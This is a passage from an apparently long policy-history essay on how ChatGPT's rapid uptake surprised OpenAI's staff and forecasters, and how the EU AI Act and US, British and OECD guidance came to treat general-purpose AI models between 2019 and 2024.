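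ChatGPT's success seems to have depended on both its free chat window and the quality of its answers. Meta's BlenderBot 3 also had a free chat window and was built on a model with as many parameters as GPT-3, but its answers were often poor and the public soon lost interest. InstructGPT gave good answers but had no such window, and it reached mainly developers and their customers. It is impossible to say how much each factor contributed, because OpenAI changed the training, the interface and the price all at once, and BlenderBot 3 differed from ChatGPT in other ways too, such as being open only to Americans. Jan Leike, one of ChatGPT's makers, told Heaven "Honestly, we don't understand" when asked what was driving its spread.

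Some of it was probably the way such things spread. Schulman remembered his Twitter feed filling up with screenshots of ChatGPT's answers, each of which was a free advertisement. Suppose 10,000 people try a chatbot on the first day, and the total then grows by the same factor every day. Four days later:

- If the total grows by half each day, there are about 51,000 users.
- If it doubles each day, there are 160,000.
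- If it triples each day, there are 810,000.

The lowest of these is near the top of the usual range on Slack, and the highest is close to what happened. A person could judge the chatbot's quality perfectly and still be off by a factor of sixteen because of a modest error in estimating how often users would show it to their friends.

### A question that the forecasters were not asked

The surveys and tournaments had no questions about public use. Kokotajlo's 2021 story came closer but gave no number of users. The guesses on Slack were numerical forecasts of use, but they were private and made just before the launch.

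If someone had asked in November 2022 whether a new chatbot would have 100 million users by the end of January, a good forecaster might not have done much better than OpenAI's staff. Even successes like Facebook, Twitter and Instagram each took more than two years to reach that number, and almost no new apps ever do. A probability of well under 1% would have been reasonable, even though UBS later estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million users by then.

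Predicting whether *some* general-purpose chatbot would have 100 million users by the end of 2025 would have been much easier. One company had to release a decent chatbot free or at a low price, and it had to spread about as fast as Instagram. At Instagram's pace, a chatbot launched on the same day as ChatGPT would have reached 100 million users in the spring of 2025. Someone who had used InstructGPT and took the scaling results seriously could have given this a fair chance, perhaps one in three, without foreseeing anything about the launch. This longer-term question was also more useful to a legislator drafting rules meant to last a decade. The staff were mainly wrong about the speed of adoption, which matters much less to a parliament than to the people running the servers.

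### What outsiders could not know

Outsiders lacked some important facts, including GPT-4's scores. The forecaster who stayed out of the MMLU question because he already knew GPT-4's result acted properly, but the crowd's forecast therefore left out the best information anyone had. When he mentioned this afterwards, some readers disagreed about whether he should have stayed out. One said that prediction markets exist to draw out this kind of knowledge. Another replied that employees and outside testers have promised to keep secrets, and that trading on them breaks the promise even if it helps the market. As long as laboratories bind their testers to silence, people with inside knowledge will usually stay out, and public forecasts about unreleased models will tend to lag behind what a few dozen people know.

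Outsiders could not have known the launch date, because OpenAI set it only two weeks ahead, after shelving the project that autumn. Google, DeepMind and Meta were also working on chatbots, so a public success from some company within a year or two looks fairly likely, but nobody could have predicted from published research that it would come in November 2022.

But the people who guessed on Slack could use GPT-4, had read customers' requests, and knew the launch date, so secrecy can't explain why they expected only a few tens of thousands of users. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, suggested to Heaven that their closeness to the models caused the mistake: "we forget how surprising they can be for the outside world". After two years with the technology, they were no longer amazed by it, while most of the people who signed up that week had never seen anything like it.

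## How the EU's 2021 draft law sorted AI by purpose

OpenAI's staff misjudged how many people would use their own chatbot. The officials who drafted the European Union's AI law had the harder task of deciding, years in advance, which uses of AI would be dangerous enough to regulate. The European Commission published their draft, *Harmonised rules on Artificial Intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)* (2021), on 21 April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT came out. Much like existing EU law on toys, lifts and medical devices, it based a company's duties on what the company said its product was for.

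### From ethics guidelines to product law

The work began in 2018, when the European Commission, the EU's executive, set up a group of 52 experts. Their *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019) listed general requirements such as human oversight, sound data and transparency. The guidelines also stated that people have a right to know when they are dealing with a machine, which later became the draft's main rule on chatbots. More than 350 organisations tried out the requirements, according to the memorandum the Commission attached to its draft.

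The guidelines were voluntary. In February 2020 the Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* proposed binding rules, mainly for high-risk applications. An application would count as high-risk if both its sector, such as health care or transport, and its particular use were risky. The public consultation, which closed on 14 June 2020, drew 1,215 replies, and most respondents preferred rules based on risk to rules for all AI. OpenAI had begun taking applications to use GPT-3 only that month, so hardly any respondents could have tried it.

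The drafters had ten more months to work on the proposal. They compared a voluntary label, separate rules for each sector, rules for high-risk systems only, and rules for all AI systems regardless of risk. Only the last option would have put the same requirements on a system like GPT-3 however people used it. The Commission chose rules for high-risk systems, with voluntary codes of conduct for most of the rest, partly to keep compliance costs down.

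### How purpose decided the duties

The draft defined an AI system as software that uses one of several listed techniques and can, for objectives set by people, generate "content, predictions, recommendations, or decisions". This broad definition clearly covered GPT-3, which generates content and uses machine learning, one of the listed techniques.

Under the draft, the duties attached to an AI system depended mostly on its intended purpose, meaning "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider". Authorities would determine that purpose from the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents. The provider was whoever developed the system, or had it developed, and put it on the market under their own name, even free of charge. An organisation that used the system in its work was the "user", which the final law calls a deployer. A private person chatting at home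 was neither a provider nor a user and had no duties.

In its memorandum, the European Commission described classification by purpose as "in line with existing product safety legislation". The maker of a lift states what the lift is for, checks that it is safe for that use, and attaches a CE mark to show that it meets EU rules. The draft applied the same procedure to high-risk AI. *Europe fit for the Digital Age* (2021), the Commission's press release of the same day, explained the scheme as four levels of risk.

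| Level | Examples from the press release | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Social scoring by governments; talking toys that encourage children to do dangerous things | A ban |
| High | Software that sorts CVs; exam scoring; robot-assisted surgery | Strict requirements before sale |
| Limited | Chatbots | A duty to tell people that they are dealing with a machine |
| Minimal | Spam filters; video games | No new duties |

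The Commission listed chatbots under "Limited risk" and wrote that "users should be aware that they are interacting with a machine", so that they could decide whether to continue. The draft itself required providers to make sure users were told, unless it was obvious from the context. Orssich (2021), a Commission official who presented the draft that June, described the risk from bots as "impersonation". The worry was that people might mistake a program for a human being. The quality of a chatbot's answers was a separate issue, and not a pressing one for the customer-service chatbots most people knew in 2021.

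A system could be high-risk in two ways. It could be part of a product, or be a product, that already needed an outside safety inspection under EU law, as many machines and medical devices do. Or it could have a listed use in one of eight areas:

- biometric identification and categorisation, such as picking a face out of a crowd
- critical infrastructure, such as the safety of road traffic or the water supply
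- education, such as deciding who gets a university place
- employment, such as ranking applicants or choosing whom to dismiss
- essential services, such as credit scoring, welfare benefits and the dispatch of ambulances
- policing, such as judging whether evidence is reliable
- migration and border control, such as checking travel documents
- courts and democratic processes, such as helping a judge apply the law to the facts.

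The Commission had picked uses that were already causing trouble or seemed likely to do so soon. It could add more without a new law, but only if they fell within one of the eight areas and were at least as risky as those already listed. The drafters took scale into account by requiring the Commission to consider how widely people used a system and how many of them it could harm. But even if half of Europe had used a program for something outside the eight areas, the Commission could not have added that use, however much harm it did, without new legislation to create a ninth area.

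The provider of a high-risk system had to assess and reduce its risks, use suitable training data, document how it worked, and build in logging and human oversight. In most of the eight areas the provider checked its own compliance, but remote biometric identification generally needed an outside inspector. The deployer had to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system's performance and keep records.

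### One model in three products

Suppose a laboratory advertises a model like GPT-3 as able to do almost any task in English. One software firm uses it to build a customer-service bot for an airline. Another uses it to build a tool that ranks job applicants, and sells the tool to a bank. The laboratory also offers the model directly to the public as an open-ended assistant, and people ask it for medical advice.

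| Product | The laboratory | The product's provider | The deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer-service bot | No duties | The airline must make sure customers know it is a machine | No further duties |
| Tool that ranks applicants | No binding duties | The software firm has all the high-risk duties | The bank must follow the instructions, monitor the tool and keep logs |
| Open-ended assistant | Must make sure people know it is a machine, unless this is obvious | The laboratory itself | None, if a private person asks |

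An airline counts as the provider of its bot if it had the bot made and put its own name on it. Its only duty under the draft is to tell customers they are dealing with a bot. If the bot invents a refund policy, a customer has to rely on consumer law, as she would if an employee had made the mistake, which seems reasonable.

The drafters had products like the hiring tool in mind. *New rules for Artificial Intelligence*, the Commission's questions and answers as reprinted by EACCNY, a New York chamber of commerce, gives almost the same example, in which the developer of a CV-screening tool is the provider and a bank is the user. The draft therefore covered a hiring tool built on a language model without any special rule for language models. If applicants chatted with the tool, its provider would also have to tell them that it was a machine, because one system could fall under more than one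 level of risk.

But the software firm would have trouble carrying out these duties. The draft required training data to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". A recital (one of the numbered explanations at the front of an EU law) softened this to what the system's purpose required. Even so, the firm did not collect the text that the model learned from and probably cannot inspect it, and nobody could remove every error from a large part of the web. The firm can still change the names on a set of CVs to see whether the ranking changes, and design the tool so that a recruiter makes the decision. But if it finds that the model is biased, it can only work around the problem or find another supplier.

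Another recital did cover the laboratory's situation. It called for suppliers of software, data and "pre-trained models" to cooperate, "as appropriate", with the providers and users of AI systems. Recitals help courts interpret a law but create no duties by themselves, and none of the draft's articles required the laboratory to answer the firm's questions.

The gap is largest for the open-ended assistant. Medical advice was not in any of the draft's eight high-risk areas. The drafters left most of health care to medical-device law, through which a program sold to diagnose heart disease would normally have been high-risk. But that law also classifies products by the maker's stated purpose, and a general assistant does not become a medical device because somebody asks it about chest pains. Even if the assistant advised millions of people about their symptoms, the laboratory's only duty under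 the draft would have been to notify them that they were using an AI. It would not have needed to give that notice if the website plainly called the assistant an AI.

The European Commission cited the 2001 General Product Safety Directive as a "safety net" for products that were not high-risk. This was weak protection, because it was unclear whether the directive covered software that was not part of a physical product.

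The draft defined "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside a system's intended purpose that could be expected from ordinary human behaviour. Asking an assistant about one's health, when the provider had not intended that use, fit this definition. But a provider had to plan for such misuse only if its system was already high-risk, and even predictable misuse could not make a system high-risk.

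The same gap could arise in hiring. Suppose a recruiter pastes 200 CVs into the public assistant and asks for the best five. The applicants face the same danger as those at the bank, and the same model does the ranking, but the laboratory never offered the assistant for hiring. A few days before the draft was published, Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *EU Proposes New Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2021) described a rule that passed the provider's duties to anyone who changed the intended purpose of a high-risk system already on the market. The published draft kept this rule, but it did not apply here because the assistant was not already high-risk. An authority might have argued that the recruiter's employer had put its own hiring system into service, but that argument would have been weak, since the employer had developed nothing and the recruiter had only typed a request.

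### Whether to regulate the use or the model

There is still a good case for regulating uses. A model that writes birthday poems and ranks job applicants can ruin someone's prospects only when it ranks applicants, and strict rules for the model would also restrict its use for poems. The harm to an applicant also depends on factors such as whether a recruiter reads the rejected CVs and whether anyone hears complaints. The laboratory cannot see these factors, but the bank knows them and the software firm can ask about them.

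Rules about uses may also last longer than rules about technology. Unfair hiring will be a problem whatever software employers buy. If the drafters had written duties for models of GPT-3's size or larger, the law would not have covered the small version of InstructGPT that OpenAI's contractors preferred to GPT-3.

One argument against checking only the products built on a model is that it repeats a lot of work and leaves out the laboratory that made the model, which is best placed to do it. If fifty firms built hiring tools on one model, and that model marked down people who had taken time off to raise children, the draft would have required each firm to look for the problem separately, and some would have missed it. The laboratory could have corrected it once for everyone, but the draft gave it no duty to look.

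The draft's list of uses also left gaps. It required labels on realistic fake images, audio and video, but not on text, although GPT-3 could already write convincing news articles. Someone who ran a website full of machine-written news would not have had to disclose that a machine wrote it.

The provider's control over the stated purpose seems to me the weakest part of the design.

MLex's *How AI's 'intended purpose' could define companies' EU regulatory burden* says the concept "sits oddly" with general-purpose systems. If a company advertised a model for "almost any task", an authority could decide that the company had named none of the listed uses, so the high-risk duties did not apply. Or it could decide that the company had named all of them, and must show that the model was fit for hiring, policing and the courts before anyone could use it, even for harmless tasks. The first reading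 would have rewarded vague advertising, and the second would have kept such models off the market or driven companies to rule out the listed uses in their small print.

The arguments for regulating uses leave room for some duties on the model's developer too. EU law already worked at both levels for chemicals. The manufacturer of a substance has to assess its dangers before other companies put it into paint or furniture, and the makers of some finished goods have their own safety duties. The draft law set duties for finished AI systems but not for the models they were built on.

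### What the drafters took for granted

The drafters assumed that each product has one purpose, and the designers of the surveys and tournaments had assumed much the same. This was already doubtful in April 2021, when hundreds of apps were using GPT-3. The drafters did expect AI to change, and called their definition of it "future-proof". They let the Commission update the list of techniques and, within the eight areas, the list of high-risk uses. Neither power was much help with a general-purpose chatbot, because its technique was already listed and it had too many uses to be listed as a single high-risk use.

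The drafters also assumed that a provider knows what its product is for. This was more accurate in 2021 than it seems now, because OpenAI still reviewed apps built on its models before they launched and so had a fair idea of what each one did. It knew much less about what people typed into them, as AI Dungeon's players showed. When a company offers the public an empty text box, each user decides what the product is for, and the company finds out afterwards, if at all.

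The belief that risk depends on the final use has held up better. It is true of the bank's hiring tool, where the damage depends on how the bank uses the ranking. It fails when a flaw in the model spreads to every product built on it, or when the final use is a private conversation for which no deployer is responsible. The recital on pre-trained models suggests that the drafters knew companies built on other companies' models. They seem to have thought of the laboratory as a parts supplier, like a firm that sells brakes to a carmaker. But a brake maker can test its product for its intended use before selling it, while a laboratory can't test a general-purpose model for every use.

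## How general-purpose models entered the EU law, 2021 to 2024

The 2021 draft of the EU's AI law set duties only for finished systems. Researchers wrote to the European Commission about general-purpose models within four months of the draft's publication, and EU governments had drafted three versions of clauses on them before ChatGPT came out. These later events don't fit a common account of the law, in which ChatGPT arrived in the middle of the negotiations and took everyone by surprise, though the 2021 draft does.

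### The warnings of August 2021

The Commission invited comments on its draft in the summer of 2021. On 10 August, six researchers, most of them at Cambridge, responded with *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission’s Proposal for a Regulation* (Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues, 2021), which warned about increasingly general systems such as GPT-3. They expected firms to buy such a system ready-made and adapt it for sensitive work, such as in law or health care. The draft did not make clear whether the original developer or the adapting firm had to meet the requirements, which could create loopholes. They urged the Commission to settle this "now, before these systems become more dominant in the market".

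They also pointed out that people might rely on an AI assistant for financial, legal or medical advice, which didn't seem to fall under any of the draft's eight high-risk areas. They proposed letting the Commission add uses outside those areas. Their example comes close to describing what people would do with ChatGPT, although the researchers did not predict when such assistants would appear or how popular they would be.

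The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, pointed out the gap in the same consultation, in its *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act*, dated 4 August 2021. A busy official could have overlooked the point in either paper. In the Cambridge submission, it was one of nine main recommendations, alongside requests for clearer examples and a database of accidents. But by the end of November, the governments' version of the law had a separate section on general-purpose systems.

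### No purpose, or every purpose

The European Parliament and the Council, which is made up of ministers from the member states, must both agree to an EU law. Each settles on its own version of the Commission's proposal, and then the three institutions negotiate a final text. The country holding the Council's presidency, which rotates every six months, drafts the compromises within the Council. The duties of a company like OpenAI changed a good deal during this process.

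| Version | Date | What ChatGPT's maker would have had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Commission draft | April 2021 | Make sure people know that they are talking to a machine |
| Slovenian text | November 2021 | At most the same |
| French text | May 2022 | The same, plus most of the high-risk requirements, unless it could credibly rule out high-risk uses |
| Council position | December 2022 | The same notice at first; some high-risk requirements once the Commission had worked out how to apply them |
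| Parliament position | June 2023 | Reduce foreseeable risks, test and document the model, guard against illegal content, summarise copyrighted training material |
| Final Act | June 2024 | Document the model, inform developers who build on it, respect copyright, summarise the training content; more for the most capable models |

Slovenia circulated its compromise on 29 November 2021, a year and a day before ChatGPT's launch, after 18 governments had submitted written comments. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) added Article 52a, which covered systems with widely applicable functions, such as speech recognition, translation and question answering. Under an accompanying recital, such systems "should not be considered as having an intended purpose", so selling or using one would not, by itself, trigger any duty.

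The 2021 draft did not make clear whether a company that advertised a model for almost any purpose had named all of the high-risk uses or none of them. Slovenia's proposal treated the company as having named none, and anyone who then put the model to a high-risk use would count as its provider. An employer whose recruiter pasted 200 CVs into a public assistant, for example, would have taken on all the duties of a maker of hiring software. This closed one gap but put the burden on the party that knew least about the model. As in the 2021 draft, the request that the model's developer cooperate appeared only in a recital.

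OpenAI might even have escaped the duty to tell people that ChatGPT was a machine by arguing that the article exempted question-answering programs. An authority could have replied that a chat website does have a purpose, which is to converse with people. In the same document, the presidency added "generative AI systems (such as text, video or images)" to the explanation of what counts as AI, so the exemption was not due to ignorance of programs that write.

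France took over the presidency in January 2022 and reversed the exemption on 13 May. The Council of the European Union's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022) replaced Article 52a with three new articles. The provider of any general-purpose system that might be used for a high-risk purpose would have to manage risks, check the training data, write documentation and instructions, and make the system accurate and secure. These were most of the high-risk requirements, but not automatic logging or human oversight. The provider would check its own compliance. It would also have to give firms building high-risk products on the model the information they needed, which the 2021 draft had not required. Where a requirement depended on the system's intended purpose, the provider would have to consider every possible high-risk use instead.

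A provider could avoid these duties by explicitly excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions. The exclusion had to be in good faith and did not count if the provider had sufficient reason to expect misuse. A company that offered the public a free chatbot open to any prompt would have had trouble meeting that condition. Small and medium-sized companies, which in EU law have fewer than 250 staff, were exempt however capable their models were.

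The Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022), published the same month, contains the main arguments for such duties. The institute warned that one flaw in a model could spread to every product built on it. It also argued, following ALLAI, an organisation that promotes responsible AI, that small European firms might be unable to bring somebody else's model up to the high-risk standard. The institute rejected Slovenia's premise that a general-purpose system has no purpose. It reasoned that a program that spots skin cancer in pictures has one purpose and gains a second if it also spots potholes, so a general-purpose system has many. It wanted an outside inspector to check these systems before sale, which France did not propose.

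Microsoft objected in an open letter that autumn that without knowing a tool's purpose, "there is no way of being able to comply" with the high-risk rules. The objection has some merit, since a developer can't test a general-purpose model for every use. It is weaker against duties to document a model and share what the developer knows, because a developer can do both without knowing the customer's purpose.

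### A position settled before the launch

At a meeting on 17 May 2022, some countries welcomed the new duties in the French text and others wanted general-purpose AI to "not be covered by the regulation", according to minutes quoted in *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns, 2023). The Czech presidency, which followed the French, found a compromise in late September. Some high-risk requirements would apply to general-purpose systems, but only after the Commission had held a consultation, studied the likely effects and adopted an implementing act (a detailed rule that does not need a new law). Schyns expected this to take at least a year and a half.

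These clauses did not change again before the ministers voted, according to Open Future's *The Council adopts common position on the AI Act*. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations* reported agreement on 18 November. The file that went to ministers, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), is dated 25 November. ChatGPT came out on 30 November, and the ministers formally adopted the position on 6 December. Only the formal vote came after the launch, although Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) places the Council's proposal "just after the launch of ChatGPT".

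The Council had only a limited policy on general-purpose models when ChatGPT appeared. Creative Commons' *As European Council Adopts AI Act Position, Questions Remain on GPAI* (2022) noted that many of the risk-management requirements would apply to all such services, but that how they would apply was still undecided. Until the Commission settled this, OpenAI would have had to do little more than under the original draft.

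### What lobbying explains

Companies lobbied hard over these clauses. Schyns, who wrote for the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, obtained many of their papers through freedom-of-information requests. In April 2022 a Google vice-president argued in public that firms adapting a model for a high-risk task, not the model's developer, should be responsible for compliance. In July Google told the Commission that some of the requirements "would be difficult or impossible to meet in practice". In September the US government sent the Czech presidency a paper with much the same message. BusinessEurope, a federation of employers' groups, complained that broad rules for general-purpose AI contradicted the law's risk-based approach.

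Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, reports that OpenAI also took part in the debate over the law. Three of its staff first met Commission officials in Brussels in June 2022, worried that the law would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk. In September, two months before ChatGPT's launch, the company sent officials a seven-page paper stating that "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system". It also objected to a proposed amendment that would have made a system high-risk if it generated text or pictures that people could mistake for human work.

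Both sides claimed to be protecting small firms. The Software Alliance, a trade group that Microsoft helped to create, organised a letter warning that duties on general-purpose AI would deprive small companies of useful tools. The European Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, advised its members not to sign, because they would have to handle compliance themselves if the developers had no duties.

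None of this can explain the Slovenian exemption, because the papers on general-purpose AI that Schyns quotes date from 2022, when companies were defending an exemption that already existed. Her documents from 2021 show Microsoft discussing start-ups and competition from China with the Commission, and Facebook saying it was in touch with governments about the law. Companies may have asked for Article 52a privately, since Council diplomats do not have to declare their meetings with lobbyists. But Schyns also found a simpler explanation in the Council's minutes, which record that the Commission saw no need even to define general-purpose systems, "as only high-risk use is regulated". Officials who believed that could have written the exemption without being lobbied.

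Lobbying is a better explanation for the Council's decision to postpone the rules. The companies asked for weaker duties in papers that arrived between the French text and the Czech one, and the Czech presidency more or less produced what they wanted. Still, several governments had opposed the French text within days, and nobody had a good answer to Microsoft's point about unknown purposes. The Czech presidency also needed a deal by December, so it might have postponed the rules even without the lobbying.

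Open Future's *Future of Life Institute open letter for the inclusion of GPAI* (2022) records that ten civil society groups asked on 25 October for duties on the developers of general-purpose systems. Chatbots came first in their letter's list of products that firms might build on a single model. Open-source groups had a narrower concern. Creative Commons wanted developers who give their software away to share information with the people who build on it, but thought the law should not hold them responsible for what those people did.

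### Parliament and the final bargain

Members of Parliament were divided along similar lines before ChatGPT. They had tabled thousands of amendments to the draft by June 2022, and Schyns describes several on general-purpose AI. The Greens and the Left wanted to treat a system as high-risk if its uses were "undetermined or indeterminate". The liberal group Renew wanted its developer to meet only requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The conservative ECR group wanted no duties, and its amendment repeated the main sentence of Slovenia's Article 52a almost word for word.

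The argument became much more urgent after ChatGPT's launch. In March 2023 the two members of Parliament leading the work, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, proposed classifying systems that write complex text without human oversight as high-risk, and named ChatGPT as an example. Axel Voss of the centre-right EPP replied that this would make many harmless activities high-risk. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 67 meetings on AI between lobbyists and members that month, the most in any month of 2023. By October, members had reported 277 meetings for the year, 185 of them with industry and its associations and about one in ten with civil society. These counts are incomplete because most members don't have to report their meetings.

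In April 2023, a group of researchers led by Kak and Myers West argued against any exemption in *General Purpose AI Poses Serious Risks, Should Not Be Excluded* (2023), which had more than 50 signatories. Those who wanted strict rules did not always agree on why. AlgorithmWatch wanted general-purpose AI regulated, but it considered warnings about the end of humanity a distraction from present harms and refused to support the Future of Life Institute's call for a six-month pause in developing such systems.

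On 14 June 2023 Parliament adopted a version that gave general-purpose models their own duties without classing them as high-risk by default. This version borrowed the term "foundation model" from the 2021 Stanford report. A new Article 28b would require developers to identify and reduce foreseeable risks with the help of independent experts, test their models, and document them for the firms that built on them. Developers of models that generated text or images would also have to disclose that the output was machine-made, prevent illegal content, and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training.

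Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights told Perrigo that OpenAI "got what they asked for", since the high-risk label was gone. She was right about the label, but the result was still stricter than OpenAI had wanted in 2022, when it argued that it would be enough to label AI content and tell users they were dealing with a machine. The requirements Parliament had just proposed were more than a formality, since a Stanford study cited by Corporate Europe Observatory found that most developers did not meet them.

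The final negotiations brought another round of lobbying, in which Meta sent governments a 134-page table of suggested wording changes. The French government had introduced duties for these systems in 2022 but now found Parliament's version too strict. By then, France had a promising developer of its own, Mistral. Some 150 European companies warned in an open letter that the costs would leave Europe behind the United States. Brakel and Uuk (2023), in *FLI Position Paper*, answered that computing power, data and talent, not regulation, would decide Europe's place in AI.

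The companies appear to have won about half of what they wanted in the presidency's proposal of 28 November (Council of the European Union, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2023). Microsoft had asked to remove the independent experts, and the proposal dropped them from the developers' duties. Google, Microsoft and Meta had objected to reporting environmental effects, and the proposal left only the possibility of adding energy use later. But the companies had opposed disclosing copyrighted training material, and the proposal kept a public summary of the training content. Google and Microsoft had wanted to limit the transparency rules to pictures, sound and video, but the proposal required developers to mark machine-written text as well.

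The presidency also divided the models into two tiers. All developers would have basic duties, and developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning the potential for serious harm across society, would have more. A model would be presumed capable enough for the upper tier if its training took more than 10^26 calculations, and widely used enough if it had at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Negotiators reached a political deal in December 2023, and the final Act, dated 13 June 2024, entered into force on 1 August. It set the computing threshold ten times lower, at 10^25. Training GPT-3 had taken about 3 × 10^23 calculations, so the first version of ChatGPT would probably have been in the lower tier.

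Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, summarises the final duties. Every developer of a general-purpose model must:

- keep technical documentation
- give the firms that build on the model the information they need
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the content used in training.

Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence have only the last two duties, so the open-source groups got much of what they wanted. The developer of a model with systemic risk, open source or not, must also evaluate the model, run adversarial tests on it, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks. The duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover.

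A software firm that builds a hiring tool on somebody else's model is clearly better off than under the 2021 draft, because it is now entitled to information about the model. A person who asks a chatbot about chest pains has gained less, because the basic duties cover the model and its training but not the quality of medical advice, a concern the Cambridge researchers raised in 2021.

### Surprise or urgency

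Bruegel's *Adapting the European Union AI Act to deal with generative artificial intelligence* says the Commission's proposal did not anticipate ChatGPT and was poorly suited to the models behind it. Lee and Chaudhry, in *Obligations for general-purpose AI models*, add that few people outside the field had heard of general-purpose AI in April 2021, which makes its absence from the proposal less surprising. Uuk, by contrast, believes people spotted the gap early and ChatGPT only "made it politically impossible to ignore".

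Uuk is an interested party. He leads the Future of Life Institute's European policy work, was the contact for its May 2022 paper and, according to his biography, helped shape the provisions he defends. He also describes the Slovenian text too generously, as a suggestion that these models might need their own treatment, when the treatment it offered was an exemption. But readers can check his main claim against the Cambridge submission and the Council's texts, which are dated and public.

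Bruegel is right about the Commission's draft, but its point does not apply to the negotiators, who had recognised the need for a legal category for general-purpose systems. Before ChatGPT was released, they had exempted these systems, then proposed duties for them, then postponed those duties.

They do seem to have been unprepared for a laboratory to offer its model directly to everyone. The Slovenian and French clauses treat a general-purpose system mainly as something that others will put to a high-risk use or build into their own products. Neither set mentions copyright or illegal content. Parliament added provisions on both once millions of people were generating text themselves.

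Without ChatGPT, the Council's plan to leave the details to the Commission might well have survived. In February 2023 Schyns still thought Parliament might also postpone the question, and quoted a note in its working draft that general-purpose AI would be "treated separately". Four months later Parliament voted for binding duties. Other things happened in those months, including the release of GPT-4, but public attention to chatbots is the most likely reason that the law itself set out the developers' duties instead of leaving them to a later Commission decision.

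## What the United States, Britain, China and the OECD wrote

The EU was unusual in trying to write one law for all AI. Between 2018 and 2022 most other governments wrote principles, strategies and guidance, which cost companies little and which officials could change without a vote. Hardly any of these would have required much of a company releasing a public chatbot. The exception was China, where regulators issued binding rules on machine-written text, including chatbots, five days before ChatGPT came out.

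### Programs that decide

For years policymakers thought of AI mainly as software that makes or supports decisions, such as who gets a loan, a job or a flat. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, argue that their rules still carry the assumptions of that period. General-purpose models differ from such programs in four ways that matter to a regulator:

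- **Uses.** Programs that rank tenants and programs that rank job applicants can both discriminate, so one rule can cover both. A general-purpose model may also write children's stories and legal documents, and the risks of those uses have little in common.
- **Testing.** An inspector can run a credit-scoring program on past borrowers and count its mistakes. A model with no set task gives the inspector nothing obvious to count, and benchmark scores are weak evidence of how well it will do a particular job.
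- **Legal problems.** Models that produce text and pictures raise questions about copyright, libel and help with making weapons. Each belongs to a separate body of law with its own experts.
- **Responsibility.** One company trains the model, another adapts it and a third builds it into a product. After that, a court may struggle to work out whose work caused the harm.

The OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, adopted its AI principles in May 2019, three months after OpenAI announced GPT-2. Its definition of AI that year covered machines that produce "recommendations, predictions or decisions", according to the slides for *Enabling effective AI policies* (2022). Generated text such as a poem fits none of these categories, unless each next word counts as a prediction. The EU added "content" to the list in its own draft definition in 2021, and the OECD did the same in November 2023. The principles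 suited chatbots better than the definition did. Under them, companies were supposed to manage risks throughout a system's life and make people aware when they were dealing with AI, but compliance was voluntary.

In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal regulation for the president, more or less explicitly excluded general systems. OMB's *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2020) used a broad definition of AI from a 2018 statute but covered only "narrow" AI, which performs "domain-specific or specialized tasks". OMB's *DRAFT Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications* had set the same limit in January 2020, before GPT-3 was released. President Trump had ordered the guidance in February 2019 and set a deadline of 180 days, but it took nearly 21 months, FedScoop (2020) reported. When it came out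 in November 2020, selected developers had been using GPT-3 for five months.

It is debatable whether GPT-3 counted as narrow AI. It was far from the human-like machine that people usually contrast with narrow AI, but it was hardly confined to one domain. The answer made little difference, because OMB told agencies to consider new rules only after deciding that federal regulation was necessary, and to "avoid a precautionary approach". OMB also told them to compare an AI system with whatever it would replace. That is sensible advice for a chatbot that gives medical answers, since many users would otherwise search the web or get no answer.

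The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up, published its final report in March 2021. The commissioners, led by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, were mainly worried about losing a technological race with China. They wanted the government to spend $32 billion a year on non-military AI research by 2026. They also warned that hostile states would use AI to produce and target disinformation. They proposed a government centre to counter it and more research on detecting it, but both were tasks for the government and would have placed no requirements on chatbot makers.

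The White House science office (OSTP) published its *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* in October 2022, after a year of public consultation. It was the last American text before ChatGPT's release. The Blueprint dealt with "automated systems", which its definition, as quoted by Litigation Conferences, describes as systems that "determine outcomes, make or aid decisions" or do similar things. It asked developers to test a system for its intended use and also to reduce unsafe outcomes "beyond the intended use". That is broader than the EU's 2021 draft, under which even predictable misuse could not make a system high-risk. A company that followed the Blueprint would have had to consider users who ask a general assistant about chest pains. But following it was voluntary, and its first page stated that it was not government policy.

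Wang and colleagues cite the Blueprint as an example of policy for decision-making systems. One of them, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, helped write the Blueprint while working at the White House, so this is not a hostile reading.

### The OECD fills in a form for GPT-3

Some officials did examine a general-purpose model. In February 2022 the OECD published a framework for classifying AI systems (OECD 2022), in effect a form with 37 questions about a system's users, setting, data, model and tasks. OECD experts filled it in for a credit-scoring system, a program that plays the board game Go, software that runs a factory, and GPT-3.

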